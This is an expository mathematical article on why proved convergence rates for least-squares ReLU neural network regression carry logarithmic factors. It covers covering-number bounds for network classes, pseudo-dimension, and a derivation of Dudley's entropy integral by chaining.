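# Dudley's entropy integral, localisation and the logarithmic factors in neural network regression rates

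## What does a convergence rate promise, and how much can a log factor cost?

Nonparametric regression estimates an unknown function from noisy measurements of its values, assuming that the function is smooth but not that it has a particular formula. Kernel smoothers, splines and wavelets are the older methods, but neural networks can also be used. The statistician fixes the network's architecture and then chooses the weights that minimise the average squared error on the data. Theorists rank these methods by their convergence rate, which is how fast the error in the estimated function shrinks as the number of observations n grows.

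The proved rates for neural networks are usually a power of n times a power of log n. Schmidt-Hieber (2017), in *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function*, showed that deep networks built from the ReLU function, max(x, 0), reach the best possible power of n "up to log n-factors", and much of the later literature repeats this qualification. Nagler (2026), in *Optimal Approximation of Smooth Functions by ReLU Neural Networks*, removed the logarithm for targets of every smoothness and every input dimension. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Deep Nonparametric Regression with Uniformly Bounded Lipschitz Constants*, still have a logarithmic factor in their bound for networks whose sensitivity to small input changes stays bounded as the sample grows.

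### The model and the error

The data are n independent pairs $(X_i, Y_i)$, with inputs $X_i$ in the cube $[0,1]^d$ and

$$Y_i = f_0(X_i) + \xi_i, \qquad i = 1, \dots, n.$$

The target $f_0$ is the unknown function. The noise $\xi_i$ has mean zero given $X_i$, and its size depends on a noise level $\sigma$, which is the standard deviation when the noise is normal. Proofs also need the noise to have light tails. The usual condition is that it is sub-Gaussian, which in *The Goldenshluger-Lepski Method for Constrained Least-Squares Estimators over RKHSs* (2018) means essentially that

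$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{t\xi_i} \mid X_i\right] \le e^{\sigma^2 t^2/2} \quad \text{for every real } t.$$

Normal and bounded variables are sub-Gaussian, but Cauchy variables are not (*Four lectures on probabilistic methods for data science*, 2016). Papers on neural networks differ in which sub-Gaussian assumption they make. Schmidt-Hieber assumes standard normal noise, while Yang and Zhou (2023), in *Nonparametric Regression Using Over-parameterized Shallow ReLU Neural Networks*, require the observations $Y_i$ themselves to be bounded.

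The least-squares estimator $\hat f$ is the function in a chosen class F, here a class of networks, with the smallest value of

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \big(Y_i - f(X_i)\big)^2.$$

Gradient descent may stop short of that minimum. Schmidt-Hieber gives this gap its own term, defined as the expected difference between the average squared error that a training method reaches and the lowest achievable in the class. He leaves open how large the gap is for the methods people use. Nagler's theorem still holds when the gap is of the same order as the rate. The theorems therefore apply to exact or near-exact minimisers, and they do not establish whether training finds one.

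The quantity to bound is the prediction error, the mean squared distance between $\hat f$ and $f_0$ at a new input X:

$$\|\hat f - f_0\|^2 = \mathbb{E}_X\big[(\hat f(X) - f_0(X))^2\big].$$

It looks unobservable, since nobody sees $f_0$, but for squared loss it equals something more familiar. Let $\mathcal{L}(f) = \mathbb{E}[(f(X)-Y)^2]$ be the risk, the mean squared error in predicting a new observation. Substituting $Y = f_0(X) + \xi$ and expanding the square gives

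$$\mathcal{L}(f) = \mathbb{E}\big[(f(X)-f_0(X))^2\big] - 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\xi\,(f(X)-f_0(X))\big] + \mathbb{E}[\xi^2].$$

The middle term is zero because the noise has mean zero given X. The last term is $\mathcal{L}(f_0)$, the risk that remains even if we know the target. Hence the excess risk $\mathcal{L}(f) - \mathcal{L}(f_0)$ equals the prediction error $\|f - f_0\|^2$. If the noise has variance 1 and the prediction error is 0.01, the mean squared difference between new observations and their predictions is 1.01.

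Most proofs also need every function in the class to stay within fixed limits, which networks do not do automatically. Truncation, or clipping, enforces the limits. The operator $T_B$ replaces any output above B with B and any output below −B with −B, so $T_1$ sends 3 to 1 and leaves −0.4 unchanged. If the target satisfies $|f_0| \le B$ everywhere, clipping cannot increase the prediction error. When $f(x) > B$, the clipped value B lies between $f_0(x)$ and $f(x)$, so it is at least as close to the target as $f(x)$. The same argument works below −B, and averaging over inputs preserves the inequality. Clipping can, however, increase the error on the data, because a noisy observation can lie outside the limits and clipping may then move the fit away from it. Yang and Zhou fit first and clip afterwards. Kohler and Langer (2019) do the same in *On the rate of convergence of fully connected deep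 neural network regression*, clipping at a level proportional to log n, which exceeds any fixed bound on the target once n is large enough. Nagler instead minimises over networks that already include the clipping.

### Two sources of error

An estimator confined to F can go wrong because F contains nothing close to the target, or because noise has led the fit to the wrong member of F. Yang and Zhou write the corresponding bound as

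$$\|\hat f - f_0\|^2 \;\lesssim\; \text{approximation error} + \text{stochastic error},$$

where the sign $\lesssim$ hides a constant that does not depend on n. Enlarging the network lowers the approximation error and raises the stochastic error, so the best size grows with n, but slowly.

How small the sum can become depends on the smoothness of the target, which is usually measured on the Hölder scale. For $\alpha > 0$, let $m$ be the largest integer strictly below $\alpha$. A function belongs to the Hölder ball of smoothness $\alpha$ if its partial derivatives up to order $m$, including the function itself as order 0, exist and have absolute value at most 1, and if each derivative $g$ of order $m$ satisfies $|g(x) - g(y)| \le |x-y|^{\alpha - m}$. For $\alpha = 1$ we have $m = 0$, so the ball contains the functions with absolute value at most 1 and slope at most 1 in absolute value, such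 as $|x - 1/2|$ on the unit interval.

The minimax rate over such a ball is the best worst-case prediction error that any estimator can reach, whether it uses networks or not. Stone (1982), in *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression*, found it under regularity conditions. The distance between estimate and target, in mean square, shrinks at best like $n^{-\alpha/(2\alpha+d)}$, so the prediction error, which is the square of that distance, has the rate

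$$n^{-2\alpha/(2\alpha+d)}.$$

A rate of this kind means that, for some constant C, the prediction error is at most C times the power of n for every target in the ball and every n. For $\alpha = 1$ and $d = 1$ the power is $n^{-2/3}$, so eight times as much data cuts the bound to a quarter. With ten inputs it is $n^{-1/6}$, and halving the bound takes 64 times as much data. Stone's rate for the mean square error has no logarithm, but the rate for the largest error anywhere on the domain is $(n^{-1}\log n)^{\alpha/(2\alpha+d)}$, and a better proof cannot remove that logarithm.

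### Measuring the size of a class

The stochastic error depends on how many different functions in the class are available to fit the noise. Since the class is infinite, we count its functions at a finite resolution. The covering number $N(\varepsilon, F)$ is the smallest number of balls of radius $\varepsilon$, in some stated norm, that together contain F, and the metric entropy is its logarithm. For example, ten balls of radius 0.1 in the supremum norm cover the constant functions with values between −1 and 1, so the metric entropy at that radius is log 10, or about 2.3. The Hölder ball has a much larger metric entropy, which grows like $\varepsilon^{-d/\alpha}$ as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, a classical result that Nagler recalls.

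That growth already determines Stone's exponent. Ou and Bölcskei (2024), in *Covering Numbers for Deep ReLU Networks with Applications to Function Approximation*, use a result of Yang and Barron by which, under a mild condition, the optimal prediction error $\kappa^2$ solves

$$\kappa^2 = \frac{\text{metric entropy of the targets at radius } \kappa}{n},$$

up to constants. Putting $\kappa^{-d/\alpha}$ in the numerator gives $\kappa^{2 + d/\alpha} = 1/n$, and therefore $\kappa^2 = n^{-2\alpha/(2\alpha+d)}$. No logarithm appears in this calculation. One that turns up in a network bound for the same problem must come from the networks or from the proof.

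Ou and Bölcskei also give a version of the error split in which both parts are explicit. If some function in F lies within $\varepsilon$ of the target, the expected prediction error of least squares is at most a constant times

$$\varepsilon^2 + \frac{\log N(\varepsilon^2, F) + 1}{n},$$

where the constant depends on the noise level and on the largest value that the functions take. They apply it to targets with slope at most 1 on the unit interval, using networks of fixed width, depth L and weights no larger than 1. Such networks come within order $L^{-2}$ of every target, and their metric entropy at the required resolution is of order $L^2$. The bound is then of order $L^{-4} + L^2/n$. The two terms balance at $L = n^{1/6}$, and the result is $n^{-2/3}$, the minimax rate with nothing added.

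Covering numbers describe a class without reference to noise. Rademacher complexity measures more directly how well a class can follow noise. Attach to each input an independent random sign $s_i$, equal to +1 or −1 with probability one half, and compute

$$\mathbb{E}\,\sup_{f \in F}\left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n s_i f(X_i)\right|.$$

A class with only the two constant functions 1 and −1 has Rademacher complexity of about $0.8/\sqrt{n}$. If a class of functions with values between −1 and 1 can match every pattern of signs on the sample, its complexity is 1, however large n is, and least squares over that class without further constraints would also fit the noise. Gaussian complexity uses standard normal variables instead of random signs, and for the two constants it is $\sqrt{2/(\pi n)}$, again about $0.8/\sqrt{n}$. *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities* (Bartlett and Mendelson, 2002) proved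 general risk bounds in terms of both.

### Six logarithms in numbers

Kohler and Langer's theorem covers least squares over fully connected ReLU networks, in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer. For a target of smoothness 1 in one variable, it bounds the expected prediction error by a constant times

$$(\log n)^6\, n^{-2/3}$$

for sufficiently large n. (The sixth power accumulates over several steps of the proof, which a later section takes apart.) In the usual asymptotic sense the factor is negligible, because any positive power of n eventually outgrows any power of log n. "Eventually" can be a long way off. The table sets all constants to one and compares the minimax rate with the same rate carrying one logarithm, as in Yang and Zhou's bound for shallow networks with constrained weights, and carrying six.

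| n | $n^{-2/3}$ | $(\log n)\, n^{-2/3}$ | $(\log n)^6\, n^{-2/3}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^2$ | 0.046 | 0.21 | 440 |
| $10^4$ | 0.0022 | 0.020 | 1,300 |
| $10^6$ | 0.0001 | 0.0014 | 700 |
| $10^9$ | $10^{-6}$ | $2.1 \times 10^{-5}$ | 79 |
| $10^{12}$ | $10^{-8}$ | $2.8 \times 10^{-7}$ | 4.5 |

The bound in the last column rises before it falls. With $x = \log n$, it equals $x^6 e^{-2x/3}$, which increases until $x = 9$, or $n = e^9$, about 8,100. It then decreases, but falls back below one only near $n = 2.5 \times 10^{13}$. One is a natural threshold because, if the target stays between −1 and 1, an estimator that ignores the data and always predicts zero has prediction error at most one.

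Logarithmic factors also increase the sample size needed. Reducing the bound to 0.01 takes 1,000 observations without a logarithm, about 34,000 with one, and about $2.7 \times 10^{17}$ with six. More input variables make this worse because they make $a$ smaller, and $(\log n)^k n^{-a}$ increases until $n = e^{k/a}$. For a target of smoothness 1 in ten variables, with $a = 1/6$ and $k = 6$, the bound starts to decrease only after $e^{36}$, or roughly $4 \times 10^{15}$, observations.

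These figures describe the guarantee, not the actual error of a fitted network, so they do not show that least squares gets worse between a hundred observations and eight thousand. Kohler and Langer leave their constant unspecified and make no claim for small n, so setting it to one only isolates the effect of the logarithms. Ou and Bölcskei's bound of order $n^{-2/3}$ for the same kind of target shows that the problem does not require the logarithmic factor. It does not quite show that Kohler and Langer's estimator avoids the factor, because their class allows arbitrarily large weights and Ou and Bölcskei's does not.

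### The steps of the proof

The route from a class of networks to a rate has four steps, and a logarithm can enter at any of them.

1. Count the networks: bound the covering number of F at every radius $\varepsilon$.
2. Convert the count into a bound on fitted noise. Dudley's entropy integral does this by integrating the square root of the metric entropy over $\varepsilon$, which bounds the Rademacher or Gaussian complexity.
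3. Localise, by repeating the calculation for F(δ), the functions in F within distance δ of the target or of its best approximation in F.
4. Solve for the critical radius, the smallest δ at which the complexity of F(δ) is at most a constant times $\delta^2$. Its square is the stochastic error; adding the approximation error and choosing the network size to balance the two gives the rate.

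## How large is a class of neural networks?

The usual way to cover a class of networks is to round the weights to a grid. The size of the cover depends on how much rounding can change a network's output and on how many networks the grid contains.

Take fully connected ReLU networks with inputs in $[0,1]^d$, width at most W (with $W \ge d$), depth at most L, and all weights and biases between −K and K, where $K \ge 1$. Depth counts the affine maps, so a network with one hidden layer has L = 2. Write ρ for the ReLU function and let $y_k$ be the vector that layer k computes before the ReLU acts on it:

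$$y_1 = A_1 x + b_1, \qquad y_k = A_k\,\rho(y_{k-1}) + b_k.$$

The network's output is $y_L$. Each layer has at most $W^2$ weights and W biases, so the number of parameters p is at most $LW(W+1)$, which is of order $W^2L$.

### How a change in the weights spreads

Suppose two networks have the same layer widths, and their corresponding weights and biases differ by at most η. *Three Quantization Regimes for ReLU Networks* (Ou, Schenkel and Bölcskei, 2024) bounds the difference between the networks' outputs by induction over the layers.

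They begin with the size of the signal. A unit adds up at most W inputs, each multiplied by at most K, and then a bias of at most K. The largest entry of $y_k$ therefore grows by a factor of at most $(W+1)K$ per layer, and $\|y_k\|_\infty \le (W+1)^kK^k$. Now let $e_k$ be the largest difference between the two networks at layer k. Part of it arises in layer k itself, where slightly different weights act on the same signal. The rest comes from the layer before, and the weights magnify it by at most WK. The ReLU never widens a difference, so

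$$e_k \le \eta\,\big(W\|y_{k-1}\|_\infty + 1\big) + WK\,e_{k-1}, \qquad e_1 \le (W+1)\,\eta.$$

Inserting the bound on the signal gives $e_k \le k(W+1)^kK^{k-1}\eta$, and at the last layer

$$\|f-g\|_\infty \le L\,(W+1)^L K^{L-1}\,\eta.$$

For W = 100, L = 10 and K = 1, the factor in front of η is about $1.1 \times 10^{21}$. Some networks come fairly close to this bound, even though it looks very pessimistic. One example has a single input, every weight equal to 1 and every bias equal to 0. The input reaches the output along $W^{L-1}$ paths, so the network computes $W^{L-1}x$. Each path multiplies L weights, so lowering every weight by a small η reduces the output at x = 1 by about $LW^{L-1}\eta$, or $10^{19}\eta$ for the same width and depth.

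### Counting the networks on the grid

Ou and Bölcskei turn this lemma into a cover. They round each weight towards zero to a multiple of $2^{-b}$, which moves it by at most $2^{-b}$ and keeps it between −K and K. If b is the smallest whole number for which

$$L(W+1)^LK^{L-1}\,2^{-b} \le \varepsilon,$$

then every network lies within ε of its rounded version in the supremum norm. The same networks also form a cover in mean square, since the mean-square distance never exceeds the supremum distance.

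It remains to count them. There are at most $LW^{L+1}$ ways to choose the depth and the layer widths, and each weight has at most $2^{b+1}K+1$ possible values, so the grid contains at most

$$L\,W^{L+1}\,\big(2^{b+1}K+1\big)^{LW(W+1)}$$

networks. On taking logarithms, the choice of architecture hardly matters. What counts is the number of weights times the logarithm of the number of values per weight. Ou and Bölcskei's bound is

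$$\log N(\varepsilon, F) \le C\,W^2L\,\log\frac{(W+1)^LK^L}{\varepsilon}, \qquad 0 < \varepsilon < \tfrac12,$$

and C = 30 suffices. In the example, with ε = 0.01, the grid needs 77 binary places. There are at most 101,000 weights with $2^{78}+1$ possible values each, and the logarithm of the count is about 5.5 million. The expression to the right of C is about 5.1 million, so here a constant of 1.1 would do.

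This procedure counts weight settings, so it can count the same function more than once. For example, reordering the units within a hidden layer doesn't change the function. A network with nine hidden layers of 100 units has $(100!)^9$ such reorderings, but removing all these duplicates would lower the logarithm of the count by only about 3,300 out of 5.5 million.

Could some cleverer cover still be much smaller? For W and L of at least 60, Ou and Bölcskei prove that it could not. The metric entropy is then also at least

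$$c\,W^2L\,\log\frac{(W+1)^LK^L}{\varepsilon}.$$

The lower bound is their new contribution, and they describe the upper bound as standard. To prove the lower bound, they construct a large set of networks that are far apart, since two functions more than 2ε apart cannot lie in the same ball of radius ε. They use continuous piecewise linear functions of one variable with evenly spaced breakpoints. Half of the layers, with weights no larger than 1, can produce any such function with order $W^2L$ breakpoints, provided that its values are tiny. The remaining layers amplify it by a factor exponential in L. The height at each breakpoint can then be chosen freely from roughly $(WK)^{L}/\varepsilon$ distinguishable levels, up to constants in the exponent, so the logarithm of the number of combinations is of order $W^2L\log((WK)^L/\varepsilon)$.

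The two bounds match only in order. The constant c in the proof is about $10^{-8}$, and Ou and Bölcskei do not try to improve it. Because the orders match, covering the class more carefully cannot remove the logarithm from this entropy. A regression rate without the logarithm would need either a later step that removes it or a different class.

### Precision and depth

The logarithm in the bound has two parts:

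$$\log\frac{(W+1)^LK^L}{\varepsilon} = \underbrace{\log(1/\varepsilon)}_{\text{precision}} + \underbrace{L\log\big((W+1)K\big)}_{\text{depth}}.$$

The precision part comes from describing each weight more finely as ε shrinks. The depth part comes from the extra digits required for each weight because later layers magnify its rounding error. For W = 100, L = 10, K = 1 and ε = 0.01, the precision part is log 100, or 4.6, and the depth part is 10 log 101, or 46. Even at ε = $10^{-6}$ the precision part is only 13.8, and the two parts become equal at about ε = $10^{-20}$.

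In a regression proof, ε is usually a power of 1/n, so the precision part is a multiple of log n. If depth stays fixed while n grows, the precision part eventually dominates, and the entropy has a log n factor. If width and K stay fixed and depth grows like a power of n, the depth part is of order L and outgrows log n. The entropy is then of order $L^2$, with no logarithm. Ou and Bölcskei's regression bound for Lipschitz targets avoids a logarithmic factor in this way.

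The weight bound K affects the entropy bound only through L log K. Raising K from 1 to 10 in the example increases the depth part from 46 to 69, and letting K grow like a power of the width changes only the constant. Exponential growth with depth has a larger effect, since with $K = 2^L$ and fixed width the depth part is of order $L^2$ and the entropy of order $L^3$. Several earlier constructions for approximating smooth functions need weights that grow at least this fast. Ou and colleagues give a construction for Lipschitz functions on the unit interval that keeps every weight at most 1 in absolute value and still reaches an error of order $1/(W^2L^2\log W)$. Without such a construction, a class with small weights would have a smaller entropy bound but might not approximate the target closely enough.

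The precision part grows without limit as ε shrinks only because the weights are real numbers. Ou and Bölcskei also treat networks whose weights have a + 1 binary digits before the point and b after it. Their entropy is at most of order

$$W^2L\,\min\left\{a+b,\ \log\frac{(W+1)^L2^{aL}}{\varepsilon}\right\},$$

so it stops growing once the resolution is fine enough to separate neighbouring grid weights. A matching lower bound holds for sufficiently large networks. Regression theory nearly always allows real weights, which is why log(1/ε) stays in the formulas.

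### Sparse networks

A class can also contain very wide networks in which most weights are zero. Schmidt-Hieber uses such a class to allow more potential parameters than observations. He limits the number of non-zero parameters, here written S, and bounds all parameters by 1 in absolute value. He chose this bound because trained weights tend to stay near their starting values, and common initialisation schemes start from nearly orthogonal matrices, whose entries are no larger than 1.

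The grid argument needs little change. Rounding towards zero leaves a zero weight at zero, so the rounded network is as sparse as the original. The count must now include the positions of the non-zero weights, for which there are at most $(2W^2L)^S$ choices. That adds $S\log(2W^2L)$ to the entropy, no more than a constant times S multiplied by the depth part. Ou and Bölcskei obtain, for S at least as large as both W and L,

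$$\log N(\varepsilon, F) \le C\,\min\{S,\, W^2L\}\,\log\frac{(W+1)^LK^L}{\varepsilon}.$$

If only 5,000 weights of the example network may be non-zero, the factor in front of the logarithm falls from 100,000 to 5,000. The logarithm is unchanged, so sparsity reduces the effective number of parameters but not the number of digits required for each one.

The lower bound for sparse networks is slightly weaker. Its logarithm contains the smaller of W and $\sqrt{S/L}$ (rounded up) instead of W, where $\sqrt{S/L}$ is roughly the width of a fully connected network with S weights. For W = 1,000, L = 100 and S = 100,000, the smaller value is 32, and with K = 1 the depth part is 350 in the lower bound and 691 in the upper bound. It is not known which bound is closer to the truth, but the difference is only logarithmic.

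Entropy bounds of this kind also limit how well networks can approximate. If every target lies within ε of some network, and every network lies within ε of some centre in a finite set, then every target lies within 2ε of one of those centres. The entropy of the networks at radius ε must therefore be at least that of the targets at radius 2ε. *Minimax rates for learning spectral Barron functions by deep ReLU neural networks* (2026) uses Nakada and Imaizumi's entropy bound for sparse networks in this way, and Nagler uses Ou and Bölcskei's bound to show that his approximation result is optimal.

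### Clipping the output

Clipping the networks at a level B never enlarges a cover. For any two numbers u and v,

$$|T_B(u) - T_B(v)| \le |u - v|.$$

Clipping to [−B, B] never moves two values further apart. If B = 1, for example, the values 3 and 0.8 are 2.2 apart before clipping and 0.2 apart afterwards. Clipping the centres of an ε-cover therefore gives an ε-cover of the clipped class with no more balls than the original. This holds in both the supremum norm and mean square, so all the upper bounds above also apply to the clipped class.

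The lower bound does not carry over easily to clipped networks, because the networks used to prove it take enormous values that clipping would flatten. Still, clipping does not remove the depth part altogether, at least not at fine resolutions. Networks with weights no larger than 1 come within order $1/(W^2L^2\log W)$ of every Lipschitz function on the unit interval with values between −1 and 1, and clipping them at 1 cannot increase that error. The metric entropy of these targets is of order 1/ε, so by the comparison between networks and targets, the clipped networks must have entropy of at least order $W^2L^2\log W$ at that resolution, which is $W^2L$ times the depth part.

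### When the weights have no bound

Many papers place no limit on the weights. The covering number of the resulting class is infinite, since the class contains every multiple of each of its functions and no finite set of balls can hold them all. Clipping bounds the functions, but the covering number in the supremum norm is still infinite. The clipped ramps $T_1(t(x-a))$, which rise from −1 to 1 around the point $a$, show this. For any finite list of distinct points $a$, a large enough slope $t$ makes every pair of ramps differ by 2 somewhere, so no two fit into one ball of radius 1/2. The list can be arbitrarily long, so no finite number of these balls covers the class.

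In mean square, however, two steep ramps with nearby centres are close, because they differ only on a short interval. To use this, theorists measure the class by its pseudo-dimension, which does not depend on slope. It is the largest $m$ for which there are inputs $x_1, \dots, x_m$ and thresholds $y_1, \dots, y_m$ such that functions in the class produce all $2^m$ patterns of lying above or not above the thresholds. The constant functions have pseudo-dimension 1. With two thresholds $y_1 \le y_2$, no constant can exceed $y_2$ without also exceeding $y_1$, so one of the four patterns is missing.

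Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, determined the pseudo-dimension of ReLU networks almost exactly. For p parameters and L layers, the largest value that any architecture attains lies between

$$c\,pL\log(p/L) \quad\text{and}\quad C\,pL\log p.$$

The two agree in order unless the depth is nearly as large as the number of parameters. (The bounds are for the VC-dimension, in which all thresholds are zero. They extend to the pseudo-dimension because a threshold can enter the network as one more input with one more weight, as *A general approximation lower bound in $L^p$ norm* (2022) explains.)

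For the upper bound, Bartlett and colleagues fix m inputs and let the parameters vary. They divide the parameter space into regions, layer by layer, so that within a region no unit crosses the kink of its ReLU at any of the m inputs. Within each region the output at a given input is a polynomial in the parameters, of degree at most L. A classical result limits the number of sign patterns that m polynomials of degree D in q variables can produce to $2(2emD/q)^q$, for $q \le m$. The signal at a layer depends on the parameters of all layers up to that one, so parameters near the input enter the count again at each later layer, and the exponents add up to at most pL. In total there are at most $(4emL)^{pL}$ patterns. If all $2^m$ patterns occur, then

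$$2^m \le (4emL)^{pL},$$

which limits m to order pL log p. The factor L comes from this repeated counting. It is close to 1 if most of the parameters sit near the output.

The proof of the lower bound uses a technique called bit extraction. A single weight can store a long string of binary digits, and later layers can extract them in blocks. With order p such weights, each storing order L log(p/L) digits, the network can produce every pattern on order pL log(p/L) inputs. As in the covering bound for small weights, depth increases the number of useful digits per parameter.

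A further theorem converts the pseudo-dimension into a covering number. Ou and Bölcskei use one by Mendelson and Vershynin, which for functions between −1 and 1 bounds the mean-square entropy by a constant times the pseudo-dimension times log(2/ε). *Approximation and learning of anisotropic and mixed smooth functions* (2026) uses a similar relation from van der Vaart and Wellner's textbook. Clipping causes no difficulty, because

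$$T_1(x) = -1 + \rho(x+1) - \rho(x-1),$$

so a clipped network is an ordinary ReLU network with at most two more layers. With p of order $W^2L$, and W and L at least 2, the result is

$$\log N(\varepsilon, T_1F) \le C\,W^2L^2\,\log(WL)\,\log(1/\varepsilon).$$

Distance here is the root mean square difference under a probability distribution P on the inputs. The bound holds with the same constant for every P, including the one that puts equal weight on the n observed inputs. An earlier argument, which also covers other averaged norms, gave a bound with the square of log(WL).

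The bound for unlimited weights has more logarithmic factors than the bound for limited weights because it multiplies depth and precision instead of adding them. For W = 100, L = 10 and ε = 0.01, with all constants set to one, the bound is about 32 million for unlimited weights and about 5 million for limited weights with K = 1. At ε = $10^{-6}$ the bounds are about 95 million and 6 million. If the width is fixed, the depth is a power of n and ε is a power of 1/n, the entropy bound is of order $L^2$ for limited weights and $L^2(\log n)^2$ for unlimited ones.

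Ou and Bölcskei have no matching lower bound for the clipped class with unlimited weights, so the extra logarithms may come from the proof rather than the networks. They do show that unlimited weights improve accuracy little when the targets are Lipschitz functions on the unit interval. Networks of width $W$ and depth $L$ cannot guarantee a root-mean-square error below order $1/(W^2L^2(\log WL)^2)$, whatever their weights, and networks with weights no larger than 1 achieve $1/(W^2L^2\log W)$.

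## How does Dudley's integral turn covering numbers into a bound on fitted noise?

The second step of the proof turns covering numbers into a bound on Rademacher complexity. For fixed inputs and independent random signs $s_i$, write

$$Z(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n s_i f(X_i).$$

The Rademacher complexity is the expected supremum of $|Z(f)|$ over the class. Let $\|f-g\|_n$ be the root mean square difference between $f$ and $g$ on the $n$ inputs. The entropy bounds for networks apply to this distance too.

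To keep the formulas short, suppose the class F has diameter at most 1 and contains the zero function, so that $\|f\|_n \le 1$ for every f in F. It is enough to bound the supremum of $Z(f)$ rather than $|Z(f)|$, because if we add −f to the class for every f in F, the two suprema are equal and the number of balls in a cover at most doubles.

### Covering once

Functions that are close on the sample have similar values of Z. A random sign satisfies $\mathbb{E}\,e^{ts_i} = \cosh t \le e^{t^2/2}$, and multiplying these bounds over the n independent signs gives

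$$\mathbb{E}\,e^{t(Z(f)-Z(g))} \le \exp\!\left(\frac{t^2\,\|f-g\|_n^2}{2n}\right).$$

The difference $Z(f) - Z(g)$ is therefore sub-Gaussian with level $\|f-g\|_n/\sqrt n$. If we replace the signs with sub-Gaussian regression noise of level σ, the same calculation works, with this level and every bound below multiplied by σ.

The other ingredient is an inequality for the largest of finitely many variables. Let $Z_1, \dots, Z_N$ be sub-Gaussian with level τ, independent or not. For any t > 0, Jensen's inequality and the fact that a maximum is at most a sum give

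$$e^{t\,\mathbb{E}\max_j Z_j} \le \mathbb{E}\,e^{t\max_j Z_j} \le \sum_{j=1}^N \mathbb{E}\,e^{tZ_j} \le N e^{\tau^2t^2/2}.$$

Taking logarithms, dividing by t and choosing $t = \sqrt{2\log N}/\tau$ yields

$$\mathbb{E}\max_j Z_j \le \tau\sqrt{2\log N}.$$

For a thousand standard normal variables, the bound is 3.72, while the expected maximum is 3.24 if they are independent. *Fifty years ago, a theorem by Xavier Fernique* (2024) shows that the ratio of the two tends to 1 as N grows, so the bound is close to the best possible for many independent variables. The bound can be far too large for variables that nearly coincide.

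Now cover F with N(ε) balls of radius ε whose centres lie in F, and let c(f) be the centre nearest to f. Then $Z(f) = Z(c(f)) + Z(f - c(f))$. The first term takes at most N(ε) different values, each with level at most $1/\sqrt n$, so the maximum inequality applies. The second term is the leftover. The signs have mean square 1, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the leftover is at most ε, whatever the signs are. Together,

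$$\mathbb{E}\sup_{f\in F} Z(f) \le \varepsilon + \sqrt{\frac{2\log N(\varepsilon)}{n}}.$$

Take a class whose metric entropy is at most p log(1/ε), the form that p parameters typically produce. With $\varepsilon = 1/\sqrt n$ the entropy is at most (p/2) log n, and the bound becomes

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt n} + \sqrt{\frac{p\log n}{n}}.$$

A better choice of ε does not help much. The largest ε that keeps the leftover down to $\sqrt{p/n}$ is $\sqrt{p/n}$ itself, and the second term is then $\sqrt{p\log(n/p)/n}$, which still has a logarithmic factor unless p is comparable to n.

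This argument is wasteful because it ignores how close the centres are to one another. With p = 10 and n = 10,000, the radius is 0.01 and the cover may have $10^{20}$ centres. The maximum inequality gives the same bound for them as for $10^{20}$ unrelated variables of level $1/\sqrt n$. But most centres have neighbours only a few hundredths away, and the values of Z at two such neighbours differ by only a few hundredths of $1/\sqrt n$. Once we have bounded Z at one of them, we need only a small correction to bound it at the other.

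### Covering at every scale

Chaining makes these corrections one scale at a time. For j = 0, 1, 2, …, let $\varepsilon_j = 2^{-j}$ and let $T_j$ be a smallest set of centres in F whose balls of radius $\varepsilon_j$ cover F. At radius 1 a single ball is enough, and we can take $T_0$ to contain only the zero function. Write $\pi_j(f)$ for the centre in $T_j$ nearest to f. For any final scale J,

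$$f = \big(f - \pi_J(f)\big) + \sum_{j=1}^{J}\big(\pi_j(f) - \pi_{j-1}(f)\big).$$

Each centre $\pi_j(f)$ with $0<j<J$ appears in the sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes, and $\pi_0(f)$ is zero. The differences in the sum are the links of a chain from the zero function to the neighbourhood of f.

By the triangle inequality, a link at scale j has length at most

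$$\|\pi_j(f) - f\|_n + \|f - \pi_{j-1}(f)\|_n \le \varepsilon_j + \varepsilon_{j-1} = 3\varepsilon_j.$$

Although F is infinite, there are at most $N(\varepsilon_j)\,N(\varepsilon_{j-1}) \le N(\varepsilon_j)^2$ different links at this scale. The maximum inequality then gives

$$\mathbb{E}\sup_{f\in F} Z\big(\pi_j(f)-\pi_{j-1}(f)\big) \le \frac{3\varepsilon_j}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{2\log N(\varepsilon_j)^2} = 6\,\varepsilon_j\sqrt{\frac{\log N(\varepsilon_j)}{n}}.$$

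Each time the scale halves, the links become half as long but more numerous. The bound at each scale is proportional to the length of the links, but grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number.

To turn the sum over scales into an integral, note that $\varepsilon_j = 2(\varepsilon_j - \varepsilon_{j+1})$. Since N(u) never increases with u, the rectangle of height $\sqrt{\log N(\varepsilon_j)}$ over the interval from $\varepsilon_{j+1}$ to $\varepsilon_j$ fits under the curve $\sqrt{\log N(u)}$. Hence

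$$\varepsilon_j\sqrt{\log N(\varepsilon_j)} \le 2\int_{\varepsilon_{j+1}}^{\varepsilon_j}\sqrt{\log N(u)}\,du.$$

Adding up the links, and bounding the leftover $f - \pi_J(f)$ by Cauchy–Schwarz as before, we get

$$\mathbb{E}\sup_{f\in F} Z(f) \le \varepsilon_J + \frac{12}{\sqrt n}\int_{\varepsilon_{J+1}}^{1}\sqrt{\log N(u)}\,du.$$

If the integral converges at zero, we can let J grow without limit, and the leftover disappears:

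$$\mathbb{E}\sup_{f\in F} Z(f) \le \frac{12}{\sqrt n}\int_0^1\sqrt{\log N(u)}\,du.$$

This is Dudley's entropy integral bound. For a class of larger diameter the upper limit is the diameter instead of 1.

### Who proved it

Although the theorem bears Dudley's name, he credited this form of it to Vladimir Sudakov. Dudley's 1967 paper showed that if a certain integral is finite, a Gaussian process (a family of jointly normal random variables) can be taken to have continuous sample functions. Sudakov proved the result that statisticians use, that the integral bounds the process's expected supremum. Dudley drew this distinction in *A Conversation with Dick Dudley* (Koltchinskii, Nickl and Rigollet, 2019), when asked who had come up with entropy bounds. He told the interviewers that he had edited the Wikipedia article on "Dudley's theorem" to credit Sudakov. He had also made the correction in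 print, shortly after Sudakov's death in 2016.

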